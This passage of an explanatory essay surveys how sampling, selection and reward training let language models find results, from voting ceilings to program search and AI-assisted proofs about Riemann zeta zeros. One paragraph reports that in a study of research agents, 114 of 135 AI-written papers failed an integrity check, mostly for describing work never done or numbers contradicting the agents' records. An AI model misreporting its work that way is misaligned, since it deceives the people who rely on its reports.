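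It also has the same limit, which Bay and Yearick call the modal ceiling. This is the share of problems on which the most common answer is right. On the remaining problems, more samples make the vote more likely to be wrong. Suppose that the right answer has a probability of 30%, one wrong answer has 40%, and the rest of the samples all differ. A single sample is right 30% of the time, a vote of 100 about 11%, and a vote of 1,000 less than 0.01%, even though the right answer is almost certain to be among the 1,000 samples.

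Bay and Yearick used published samples to measure the gap between having a right answer among the samples and choosing it. The first two rows below cover grade-school word problems, and the last covers harder competition mathematics.

| Model | Samples per problem | Right answer present | Vote right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10,000 | 100% | 87% |
| Llama-3-70B | 10,000 | 100% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 256 | 88% | 45% |

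On the competition problems, a single sample was right about 27% of the time, so voting helped a lot, but accuracy improved little after about 64 samples. A majority of samples gave the right answer on only 20% of the problems. More than half of the problems that voting got right were ones where most samples were wrong, but the wrong answers were scattered, so the right answer was still the most common.

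How soon a vote settles depends on how many different answers compete. Bay and Yearick measure this with the effective number of answers, $1/\sum_a p(a)^2$, where p(a) is the probability of answer a. Thirteen equally likely answers give a value of 13, roughly the median they found on the competition problems. They suggest drawing a small multiple of that number, or a few dozen samples. This is reasonable for a whole test but can be too few for a close question. In the example with probabilities of 30% and 40%, the effective number of answers is only about four, yet a vote among 100 samples is still far from settled.

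They also define an effective number of samples, which limits how precisely repeated sampling can estimate a model's average score on a kind of problem:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Here ρ measures how strongly attempts at the same problem succeed or fail together. It is zero if all problems are equally hard for the model and one if the model always solves some and never solves the others. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ. In the data from Brown and colleagues, ρ was between about 0.4 and 0.6, so 10,000 samples of one problem gave only as much information about the overall score as about two independent samples. Further samples improve the estimate for that problem but give no information about others, so a tester should add problems instead. This limit applies to estimating a score, not to when a vote settles or whether a checker can find a right answer.

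Bay and Yearick conclude that the bottleneck is recognising a right answer, not generating one. Ma and Zhang's results for newer models only partly support this. They gave 150 competition questions to three open reasoning models and took a vote over 16 responses. The vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one response was right 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the responses included a right answer in only 43% of cases, so even a perfect selector could not have corrected most of the errors. Taking more than 16 samples would probably have produced some of the missing answers, but when questions are hard and samples are few, generating a right answer is still a large part of the problem.

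Ma and Zhang also tested what kind of evidence should override a vote. More reasoning from the same model rarely changed the answer, but programs were more useful. Each model wrote eight programs for a question, and if at least six agreed on an answer different from the vote, that answer replaced it. This corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. They didn't isolate running the code as the cause, though running code at least provides information that a further written argument doesn't.

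Help from a second model raised accuracy in some cases but didn't clearly beat using the stronger of the two models alone. When a stronger model helped the weakest one, the pair did worse than a vote over eight responses from the stronger model alone.

### Judging work that has no reliable check

There is no test suite for an essay, a strategy or the choice of a research question. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. Selection would contribute to such a gap, because a developer can generate thousands of candidate programs and test them all, but can't do the same with research proposals.

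Selection can still work without a formal check if judges can recognise work that is better than their own, as people may have done with the summaries Cunningham cited. But recognising good work isn't always easier than producing it. To pick the right date for an obscure battle, a judge may need to know the date. *The Future of Facts* (2026) mentions an experiment in which one model was no better at checking factual answers than at producing them, though the paper disputes that this holds for facts in general. It also cites cases in which models are better at generating than at checking.

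Human judges are also inconsistent. In 2014 and again in 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions and that half of the variation in scores was subjective.

Judges that noisy would still be useful selectors. If quality and noise both follow a bell curve and contribute equally to the scores, the top-scoring paper out of 100 is on average as good as the one a perfect judge would choose out of 16. Shared bias is a bigger problem than noise. If all the judges undervalue unfamiliar ideas, a larger pool gives them a larger number of conventional papers to choose instead. Silver and Sutton make a similar objection to human ratings.

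Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on open-ended research. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same failings.

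The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance over dozens of rounds and raised many of the faults that the human authors later found. In this case, AI was better at judging papers than at producing them. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and rarely changed direction, so the reviewers had no good paper to choose. A reviewer that rejects every draft also gives little help in choosing between them, even if its criticisms are right.

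The evidence is limited to two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work they were comparing with their own. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary by members of the team, acknowledges that they are known for a particular position on self-improving AI, which could have influenced the study.

Breaking a judgement into specific conditions can make open-ended work easier to check. For *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), scientists at US national laboratories listed what a follow-up to an existing paper would need to achieve. Nine AI agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met all the conditions. A separate integrity check failed 114 of them, most often because the paper described work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's records. Many of these papers looked like real follow-ups, so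 a judge who read only the text could have accepted a false one.

The best evidence against a wide gap comes from blinded comparisons. Torres describes *A Society of AI Scientists*, a twelve-week project in which 936 AI agents produced 936 studies. Raters who didn't know which papers were by AI scored the agents' work higher than recent human preprints on rigour and avoiding overclaiming, but lower on novelty and significance. AI-written papers have also passed peer review, including one at the main ACL conference on language technology in 2025, with some human help on the manuscript. That is weaker evidence, because peer review is noisy and a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes.

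A reliable score doesn't guarantee success at research either. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method that would match the gain from a method in a recent human paper the agents had never seen. The agents could run experiments and measure their progress, but the best achieved only 15% of the human method's gain.

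## Have such methods found results that no human had?

Since 2023, searches built on language models have found mathematical results that no person had found before. These results surpass the best published ones, which are the highest of the usual human baselines. The early results were mostly record-breaking constructions and depended heavily on selection. The biggest result so far, the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also required a far stronger model and an expert to guide it.

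### Searching for programs

Some problems in mathematics ask for an object, such as an arrangement of points, that is hard to find but easy to check. In a program search, the model writes a program that constructs such an object, and a checker scores the result. The best programs so far go into the next prompt for the model to build on, which makes this a form of stepwise improvement.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues (2023) introduced FunSearch, a system of this kind, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. One of their problems was to find a large cap set, which is a set of points with no three on a line. The points had eight coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, so there were 6,561 to choose from. The model wrote only a function that ranked the points. A fixed program then went down the ranking and added every point that didn't complete a line.

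The largest cap set that people had found in eight dimensions had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. The result is easy to verify. Any two points in the set lie on a line with exactly one other point in the space, so a checker only has to go through 130,816 pairs and confirm that the third point is never in the set.

FunSearch used Codey, a Google model with extra training on code, and didn't change Codey's weights during the search. It is probably the closest of the cases here to selecting from a model trained only on human data. A search needed many samples, on the order of a million programs.

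AlphaEvolve (Novikov et al., 2025), a later system from Google DeepMind, uses Gemini models to apply the same cycle to whole programs. One of its results concerns the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. This number is 12 in three dimensions and unknown in 11. The best human arrangement in 11 dimensions had 592 spheres, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593. It gave the positions as whole numbers, so a computer can check the distances without rounding errors.

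Both the search and the model contributed to AlphaEvolve's results. It did worse when Novikov and colleagues stopped feeding improved programs back into the prompt, and also when they gave it only a small model. They report that FunSearch used millions of samples and gained nothing from larger models, whereas AlphaEvolve needs only thousands and does better with stronger models.

### Hill Sampling and the frozen model

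FunSearch keeps several separate populations of programs to preserve variety, and later systems have added more machinery. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, asked how much of this is necessary. Their method stores a single program, the best one so far. In round t, the model draws N independent edits of the current program $x_t$, and a computer runs each edit once to get its score r. If y is the best of the new programs and $r^*_t$ is the best score so far, the next program is

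$$x_{t+1}=\begin{cases} y & \text{if } r(y)\ge r^*_t\\ x_t & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An edit that ties with the current program still replaces it, which adds some variety. N was 64 or 512, and the model's weights stayed fixed.

Beck and colleagues tested the method on three problems that AlphaEvolve had also been tried on. One, the circles problem, is to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. In another, Erdős's minimum-overlap problem, the program designs a curve with heights between 0 and 1 and a fixed area underneath. The checker slides the curve's complement (one minus the curve) across it and records the largest overlap, which the program tries to make as small as possible.

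The sets problem asks for a set U of whole numbers whose members have many different differences but few different sums. The score is

$$1+\frac{\log(|U-U|/|U+U|)}{\log(2\max(U)+1)}$$

For example, the set {0, 1, 3} has seven differences, from −3 to 3, and six sums, so its score is about 1.079.

In the table, the older human records come from the AlphaEvolve paper, and the last column gives the best earlier result that Beck and colleagues list. The three systems in that column also use AI.

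| Problem | Older human record | AlphaEvolve | Hill Sampling | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles (higher is better) | 2.634 | 2.635863 | 2.6359830849 | 2.6359830774 (ThetaEvolve) |
| Minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380923 | 0.380898 | 0.380876 (TTT-Discover) |
| Sets (higher is better) | 1.1447 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.21 (Hyra) |

Hill Sampling set a record among published methods for the circles, beat AlphaEvolve on the overlap problem, and fell well short on the sets. It set the circles record in less than five hours on eight GPUs, using 14 rounds of 512 samples, or 7,168 programs.

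The margins are tiny. On the circle-packing problem, Hill Sampling beat the previous published record by less than one part in 100 million. Two packings whose scores are this close are probably the same arrangement, calculated to different precision. Beck and colleagues also report a packing posted online, found by an undocumented method, that beats theirs in the fifteenth decimal place. They warn that at that level, whether a packing counts as valid can depend on the order in which the computer does its arithmetic.

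The gain over the older human record is larger, up to 0.002, but still less than 0.1%. A record like this also depends on how hard people have tried to improve it. Beating it shows that a search found something new, but is only weak evidence that a determined human effort with the same computers would have failed.

### Sampling against changing the weights

The study's comparison between methods is more informative, because each method got the same number of samples from the same model. In plain repeated sampling, the model edits the original program every time, so it can't build on earlier improvements. Beck and colleagues also tested evolution strategies, which train the model during the search. This method adds random noise to the weights, scores the programs that each altered model writes, and shifts the weights towards the alterations that produced higher-scoring programs.

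On the circles, this training raised the programs' average score but lowered their best score. Adding the noise without updating the weights produced better top programs than training did, ordinary sampling from the unaltered model produced better ones still, and Hill Sampling produced the best. On the overlap problem, Hill Sampling did about equally well with and without the weight updates. On the sets, the methods did not differ significantly.

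A discovery needs only one excellent program, so it makes sense to judge a search by its best result. A change that makes typical programs better can still hurt if it makes exceptional ones rarer. Beck and colleagues tested only one family of training methods, however, so their result doesn't show that a frozen model is generally better than one that learns during the search. TTT-Discover, which updates the weights as it searches, still has the better score on the overlap problem, but it used a much larger model, so that comparison doesn't show which approach is better either.

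The overlap result in the table came from a frozen Mistral-Small model with 24 billion parameters. Switching to a frozen gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model trained by reward to reason at length, also improved the score, to 0.380882, and closed about 70% of the gap to TTT-Discover.

Beck and colleagues also tested ten additions to the method on the overlap problem, such as keeping several good programs, favouring unusual ones and showing the model what its code had printed. None significantly improved the results, and most made them worse.

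In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026) compared 12 methods of building on earlier programs with repeated edits of the same starting program, on five tasks and with equal budgets. Building on earlier programs could win on every task, but the best method depended on the task and the model. On circle packing, repeated edits usually did better. The methods that built on earlier programs tended to lose variety over time and get stuck near a poor early program.

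To fix this, they spent part of the budget on independent samples and then built on the best of them, which helped consistently. The record run of Hill Sampling did something similar by drawing 512 edits before each change of direction. This may partly explain why such a simple method worked well there.

### What the starting hints contributed

The usual prompt for the circle problem gives the model a target score, a working program and suggestions, such as that the circles should differ in size. When Beck and colleagues removed all of this and left only the function's name, its inputs and the checking code, Hill Sampling reached the same best score. But on the overlap problem, removing the starting program gave the worst results of any method in the main comparison.

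The starting program probably hindered the search for sets. It searched among whole numbers below 250, whereas the best known sets are sparse and can run into the millions. In a separate run, Beck and colleagues replaced the program with a note describing the size and spread of the known solution, and also changed the model. That run reached 99% of AlphaEvolve's score, or about 1.147, slightly above the older human record. Human knowledge can therefore enter a search through the prompt as well as the training data, and it can misdirect the search.

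The three models were frozen only during the search. They had already gone through post-training, which turns a raw predictor of human text into an assistant. The experiment shows that selection can produce a record without further changes to the weights, but not that selection from a raw predictor would have done so. How much reward training contributed is a separate question.

### How Claude raised the bound on zeta zeros

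Searching for a proof is harder than the program searches, which had a score to improve. An unfinished proof usually can't be scored this way, because it's hard to tell whether it is one step from success or worthless. In August 2026, Anthropic described a search for a proof by an unreleased research version of its model Claude.

The Riemann zeta function is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Its zeros are the inputs at which it equals zero. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all of them, apart from a simple known family, lie on one vertical line in the complex plane, called the critical line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros outside that family are on the line, and Claude raised this proven minimum to 67.2%.

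Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, had asked Claude to attempt the full hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and over a day and a half it coordinated about 60 sub-agents, copies of Claude with their own tasks. They wrote hundreds of Python scripts, tested claims against known zeros and reviewed one another's work. Sumner mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going".

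Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found*, an annotated transcript of one sub-agent's work, shows where the main idea came from. On the evening of 3 August, Sumner asked for more ideas, and the Claude coordinating the work listed seven directions and launched four. For one of these, it told a sub-agent called E2 to study a particular quadratic form, an expression that can be rewritten as a sum of squares with plus or minus signs.

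Each zero on the line can contribute one plus sign. Zeros off the line come in pairs, and each pair can contribute one plus and one minus. E2's instructions were to count the minus signs, which might have given an upper limit on the number of zeros off the line. After about fifty minutes, E2 argued that there were no minus signs in any range a computer could reach, so there was nothing to measure.

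About an hour and a half later, E2 wrote out an argument based on counting the pluses instead. Suppose a range contains 100 zeros and the form has at least 75 pluses there. If only 40 of the zeros were on the line, the other 60 would make 30 pairs, and there could be at most 40 + 30 = 70 pluses. By the same count, 75 pluses require at least 50 zeros on the line. In general, if there are at least q times as many pluses as zeros, at least a fraction 2q − 1 of the zeros are on the line.

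To find q without locating any zeros, E2 used a standard inequality. If each square has a size $\lambda_i$, negative for a minus, and the sizes have a positive sum, then

$$\text{number of pluses}\;\ge\;\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

The primes determine both sums. The theory predicted a share of 0.750, which implies that at least half the zeros are on the line. E2's first numerical tests gave 0.766 and 0.762, and a later test gave 0.757. One of E2's scripts included a column for this quantity more than an hour before E2 wrote out the argument.

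E2 then wrote up the proof for hostile reviewers and ranked the ways it might be wrong, putting "Too strong to be new" first. The coordinating Claude also expected the result to be wrong. Another run the next morning improved the share from one half to two thirds, and the published paper builds on both results.

According to Anthropic, other sub-agents looked for counterexamples, re-proved the result from scratch and searched 54 papers to see whether someone had already found it. Two of the company's mathematicians checked the work, and two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper. Claude and another employee also produced a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

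This was selection, in that most ideas failed and the checks discarded them. But the attempts weren't independent, so it wasn't best-of-n with an n of about 650. E2 started by reading the files of three earlier sub-agents, and its successful argument reused the object from the one that had failed. We therefore can't infer from the number of failures how likely the model was to find the idea in a single attempt.

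The numerical tests could only expose false claims, so the model also had to be good enough to write and criticise long proofs. Anthropic doesn't explain in its post how it trained this version of Claude. The result is evidence of what a strong model and an extensive search can do together, with very little mathematical help from a person during the search.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

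The August result was not a step towards the full hypothesis. Even a proof that 100% of the zeros are on the line would allow exceptions, since a few zeros off the line among infinitely many don't change the percentage. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said in Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that there was no route from these approaches to the hypothesis itself.

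On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, one of the Anthropic mathematicians who had checked the August result, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for the related Dirichlet L-functions. Few people had expected it so soon. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a date for an AI-assisted proof. A human mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, had an unfinished draft of more than 900 pages.

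Most of what is public about the search comes from a short note by Alpöge, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge says that, at his direction, he and Claude tried to combine two very different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, one of them already new. He then guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

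The proof is based on a method developed by the mathematician Stepanov. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that this method proves a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. It uses polynomials with a root repeated many times, but ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repetition. The new proof imitates it with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that carry functions with certain symmetries from one setting to another. Alpöge credits Claude with working out how long the chain should be, which is the square root of X for a sum over the primes of length X.

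The human contribution was much larger than in August. Alpöge chose the approach, and his timeline of the project runs from 6 October to 16 November. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says that this result, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Quanta contrasted Alpöge's months of work with hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt each.

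Marcus (2026) goes further in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, arguing that current AI could not have done it alone. Nobody has shown that, because one guided success doesn't show what an unguided search would have found. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the mathematician who blogs as Persiflage more cautiously suspects that both Alpöge's skill and his access to better models and more computing power played a part.

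### What the Lean check established

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. They had checked four things:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis is the right one. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had already examined it.
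- The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent tools compared them.
- The reasoning is valid. Several proof checkers accepted it, including some that outside developers had written in other programming languages. Two of the checkers come with their own formal proofs that they can't accept a false result.

Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, a group at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, written with Claude, that proves the same theorems and also passed Rubinstein's checks.

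With a checker this reliable, people can trust a proof found by search before they fully understand it. Alpöge says openly that he hasn't mastered large parts of the argument, according to Maier. An expert told Quanta Magazine that the Lean version was the only reason to take the announcement seriously. Without it, mathematicians might not have been able to tell a correct proof from the many false ones that people send them every year.

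Lean can also help during a search by checking each intermediate theorem separately, but it can't determine whether a valid theorem will be useful later. Alpöge and Claude chose the route, and a better model or a better mathematician would help by making better choices.

Persiflage borrows the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of the Library of Babel, which contains every possible book. In this image, Alpöge found a book containing a proof and took it off the shelf. After a reader's comment, Persiflage agreed that the wording understates Alpöge's agency. The image also leaves out the model's prior, without which there would be far too many books to check.

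### Do such results only recombine known techniques?

One response to these successes is that the models only combined methods that people had already invented. The methods were largely existing ones. A language model wrote the program that found the record circle packing, but every part of it could have come from a textbook: several starting layouts, a well-known method of random improvement called simulated annealing, and a standard numerical optimiser. According to Anthropic, the August paper combines recent work by two groups of mathematicians with a paper from 2000.

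The November proof draws on far more. Torres quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that it uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Some of the results it uses may not have come from humans, though, since Alpöge's timeline starts with OpenAI's announcement of a result called the Stepanov determinant.

This doesn't mean that people already had the results. Many mathematicians knew the earlier papers, but the proven share of zeros had stayed at 41.6%. Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea", which the August result seemed to provide. Quanta Magazine reports that Fields medallist Timothy Gowers made a similar distinction about a geometry problem that an OpenAI model solved in May 2026. He said that the model had used difficult human mathematics but that no person should get credit for the solution.

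The word "recombination" also doesn't distinguish AI work from human work, because human proofs rely heavily on earlier theorems. According to Williams, Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians prized problems like the Riemann hypothesis because they expected a proof to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. By that standard, finding the right combination can be the achievement. If a model can do this, a prior learned from human work doesn't limit it to conclusions that people have already reached.

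Marcus's version of the objection is about usefulness. Two days after the announcement, he wrote that nobody had yet drawn general lessons from the proof, and he called its 250,000 pages inelegant. The page count is a weak part of his objection. *« C’était une blague »* (2026), Le Fil IA's summary of a report by the French site Numerama, reports that Alpöge has since said the figure was a joke. The Lean version has also already shrunk by a factor of more than 200.

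Mathematicians don't yet know whether the proof contains ideas they can use elsewhere. Rubinstein is writing a guide to it with the help of several AI models, and the draft of 22 November was 265 pages long. That draft still relies on the Lean code for the central inequality, which it reduces to 13 statements that have not yet been proved in ordinary mathematical language.

These cases don't answer a narrower form of the objection. A search guided by a human prior may succeed only where people have already supplied most of the parts, so that each step is fairly likely even though the whole solution is not. The circle packing fits this pattern well, and the August result seems to. The chain of theta lifts is the best candidate for an exception, but mathematicians would have to understand the proof much better to judge how different that step is from anything a person would have tried.

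## How much is owed to training by reward?

Developers trained the strongest systems of 2025 and 2026 first by imitation and then by reward, so those systems' successes alone can't show what selecting from a model trained on human data achieves. Reward training can make a large difference. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Lorica (2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain.

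Even that comparison mixes the effects of several changes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that heavier reward training, more computation at answer time and long written reasoning all arrived within a few months. To isolate the effect of reward training, researchers have compared open models before and after it, giving both versions the same number of samples.

### Coverage before and after training

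The best-known comparison of models before and after training by reward is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). In mathematics, it compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 8 billion, to versions that other groups had trained by reward. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The six tests ranged from school word problems to the AIME competition, with up to 1,024 samples per question. The paper also reports similar comparisons on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures.

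The reward-trained models did better with one sample, but the base models usually caught up and passed them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its reward-trained version when each had 128 samples. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model over one training run on competition problems.

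| Training steps | Training problems, 1 sample | Training problems, 256 samples | New problems, 1 sample | New problems, 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues conclude that reward training mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions that the base model could already find. The base model found a correct answer to 23 of the 30 questions on AIME 2024, and a trained version found one to 19 of those 23. In a set of about 50 programming problems, a trained model failed four that its starting model had solved and solved one that its starting model had not.

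Two other experiments support this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 word problems that a small model solved only after reward training when it always chose the most likely token. Before that training, 23.5% of the model's sampled answers to these problems were already correct, and 64 samples per problem were enough to solve all 29. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models first learned from worked examples to reason forwards, backwards or both ways. Reward training then taught a model that had learned both strategies to pick the right one for each type of problem. A model that had learned only one stopped improving at about 50–60% accuracy on harder problems and didn't develop the other.

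### Why training can lose rare solutions

Most of these experiments use an algorithm called GRPO, which draws a group of answers to each problem and scores every answer against the rest of its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive $A_i$ and lowers that of answers with a negative one. If one answer in a group of eight is right, its $A_i$ is about +2.6 and each of the others has about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts 92% of the time. Meanwhile, training on easier problems reinforces the approaches that work there, which can make the unusual approach that the hard problem needs less likely.

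Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each of 60 problems in one attempt, and a 1% chance of solving each of 40 harder ones. Training raises the first rate to 70% and lowers the second to 0.1%. The single-sample score rises from 12% to 42%, but coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 samples, falls from 97% to 69%. The model can still solve the 40 harder problems, but they take ten times as many samples on average. Similar narrowing may explain why AlphaGo's search worked better with the policy trained to imitate humans than with the one trained by reward, and why updating the weights lowered the best result in circle packing.

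### Lucky answers

Because a base model given so many tries may reach the right number by luck instead of sound reasoning, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On the school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had at least one for five of seven (with one more unclear), and the trained model for four of six.

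Checking solutions by hand isn't fully reliable either. One of the two base-model solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct contains two errors that cancel out. The model adds four numbers to get 1,924 when the total is 2,024, then subtracts 805 when it should subtract 905. The programming results, where luck matters much less, show the same pattern.

It is fairer to criticize the size of the effect. Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model with six different algorithms. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, all six versions slightly beat the base model even with 256 samples, scoring 96.4–97.4% against 96.2%. On the new competition problems, three of the six did. So the base model doesn't always win at large k, and after short training the base and trained models are often nearly level.

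### Would longer training help?

Critics also say the training runs were too short to teach anything new. More steps alone didn't help in the run shown in the table, where coverage kept falling. But in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, 2,000 more steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%.

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) changed both the length of training and the method. The model trained for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. A small penalty kept it close to a reference copy, which stopped its answers from becoming too uniform. The developers periodically replaced that copy with a recent version of the model, so the model could move further from where it started. Average single-sample scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. But single-sample scores can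 rise without any gain in coverage, and the starting model had already learned from solutions by DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained by reward.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study, ProRL, as evidence that long, carefully controlled training can widen coverage. Its method deals with the groups in which every answer fails. In each of three rounds, the researchers drew 256 samples per problem to find problems just within or just beyond the model's reach. The model then imitated a teacher model's solutions to 20 of these before ordinary reward training resumed.

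Across five models and three mathematics tests, coverage with 256 samples rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a base model had failed. The number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, so the trained models must also have failed in 38 cases that the base models had solved.

This shows that a training process that includes reward can widen coverage, but the reward may not be the cause. Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model widens coverage, and here the teacher supplied what the model couldn't find. Some of the starting scores also look too low. One of the models had already learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1, yet it got none of the AIME 2024 questions right on its first attempt. If a limit on answer length cut its solutions short,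 part of the gain could come from learning to finish within the limit. The counts of unsolved problems are also uncertain, because the published percentages for another of the models imply 53, while the paper reports 86.

### A trained program-writer against 64 samples

*Beyond Inference-Time Search* (Massoudi, Apaza and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer benefit from training by reward. The task is to choose a set of items that each have a value, but some pairs are worth more or less together than separately, and strict rules limit which items can be combined. Picking the most valuable items one by one usually gives a poor result. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen code model had to write a program that solves such problems.

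| Method | Valid solutions | Average shortfall from the best known score |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 64 programs from the untrained model | 85.6% | 28.7% |
| One program from the reward-trained model | 97.8% | 5.0% |

Before training, the model often chose a suitable method, simulated annealing, but got its central rule wrong. The rule is to always accept a change that improves the solution, and to sometimes accept one that makes it worse, with a probability that depends on how much worse. After training, nearly all of the model's working programs used simulated annealing, adapted to the rules of the problem.

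More sampling didn't match training. Massoudi and colleagues ran a tournament among 191,699 different programs from the untrained model, and none came close to the trained model's. Training used only 23,040 samples but did better because it built on partial successes, as stepwise improvement does with a frozen model. The reward gave some credit for code that ran and more for valid solutions, and it penalised the shortcut of sorting items by value, so people had put a good deal of advice into it. The trained model also beat ShinkaEvolve, a program search that used stronger commercial models, so its advantage isn't limited to the simplest form of sampling. A conventional optimiser written by people still found better solutions than any of these methods.

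### When can reward teach a new combination?

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because a solution can be new even if each of its steps is familiar. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, study a model that already has all the skills it needs but must learn which to use at each step. It gets a reward only for the final answer. They prove that what matters for each skill at each step is the ratio

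$$\rho=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{the model uses the skill here})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{it uses another})}$$

Training makes the skill more likely at that step if ρ is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. Suppose the right method leads to a correct answer only 10% of the time, because the model often makes mistakes later, while a crude shortcut is right 20% of the time. Then ρ is 0.5, and training makes the model less likely to use the right method. If a better base model reached the correct answer with the right method 40% of the time, ρ would be 2 and training would make that method more likely. Whether reward training improves a model can therefore depend on the quality of the prior.

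If the right skill has a clear enough advantage at each step, the model learns the whole sequence after a number of updates that grows with the square of its length. This is much slower growth than in sampling whole solutions, where the number of attempts needed can double with every step. But in this theory each update uses only successful answers, and the model keeps sampling until it finds one. If it almost never succeeds at the start, even the first update takes too many samples to be practical. Reward training then needs the same help as search: easier problems to start from, partial credit or hints.

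### Sharpening without training

If reward training mainly concentrates probability on answers the base model already favours, a sampler might achieve the same effect without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) presents a sampler that draws answers from the power distribution, in which each whole answer $x$ has probability proportional to $p(x)^\alpha$, where $p(x)$ is its probability under the base model and $\alpha$ is greater than 1.

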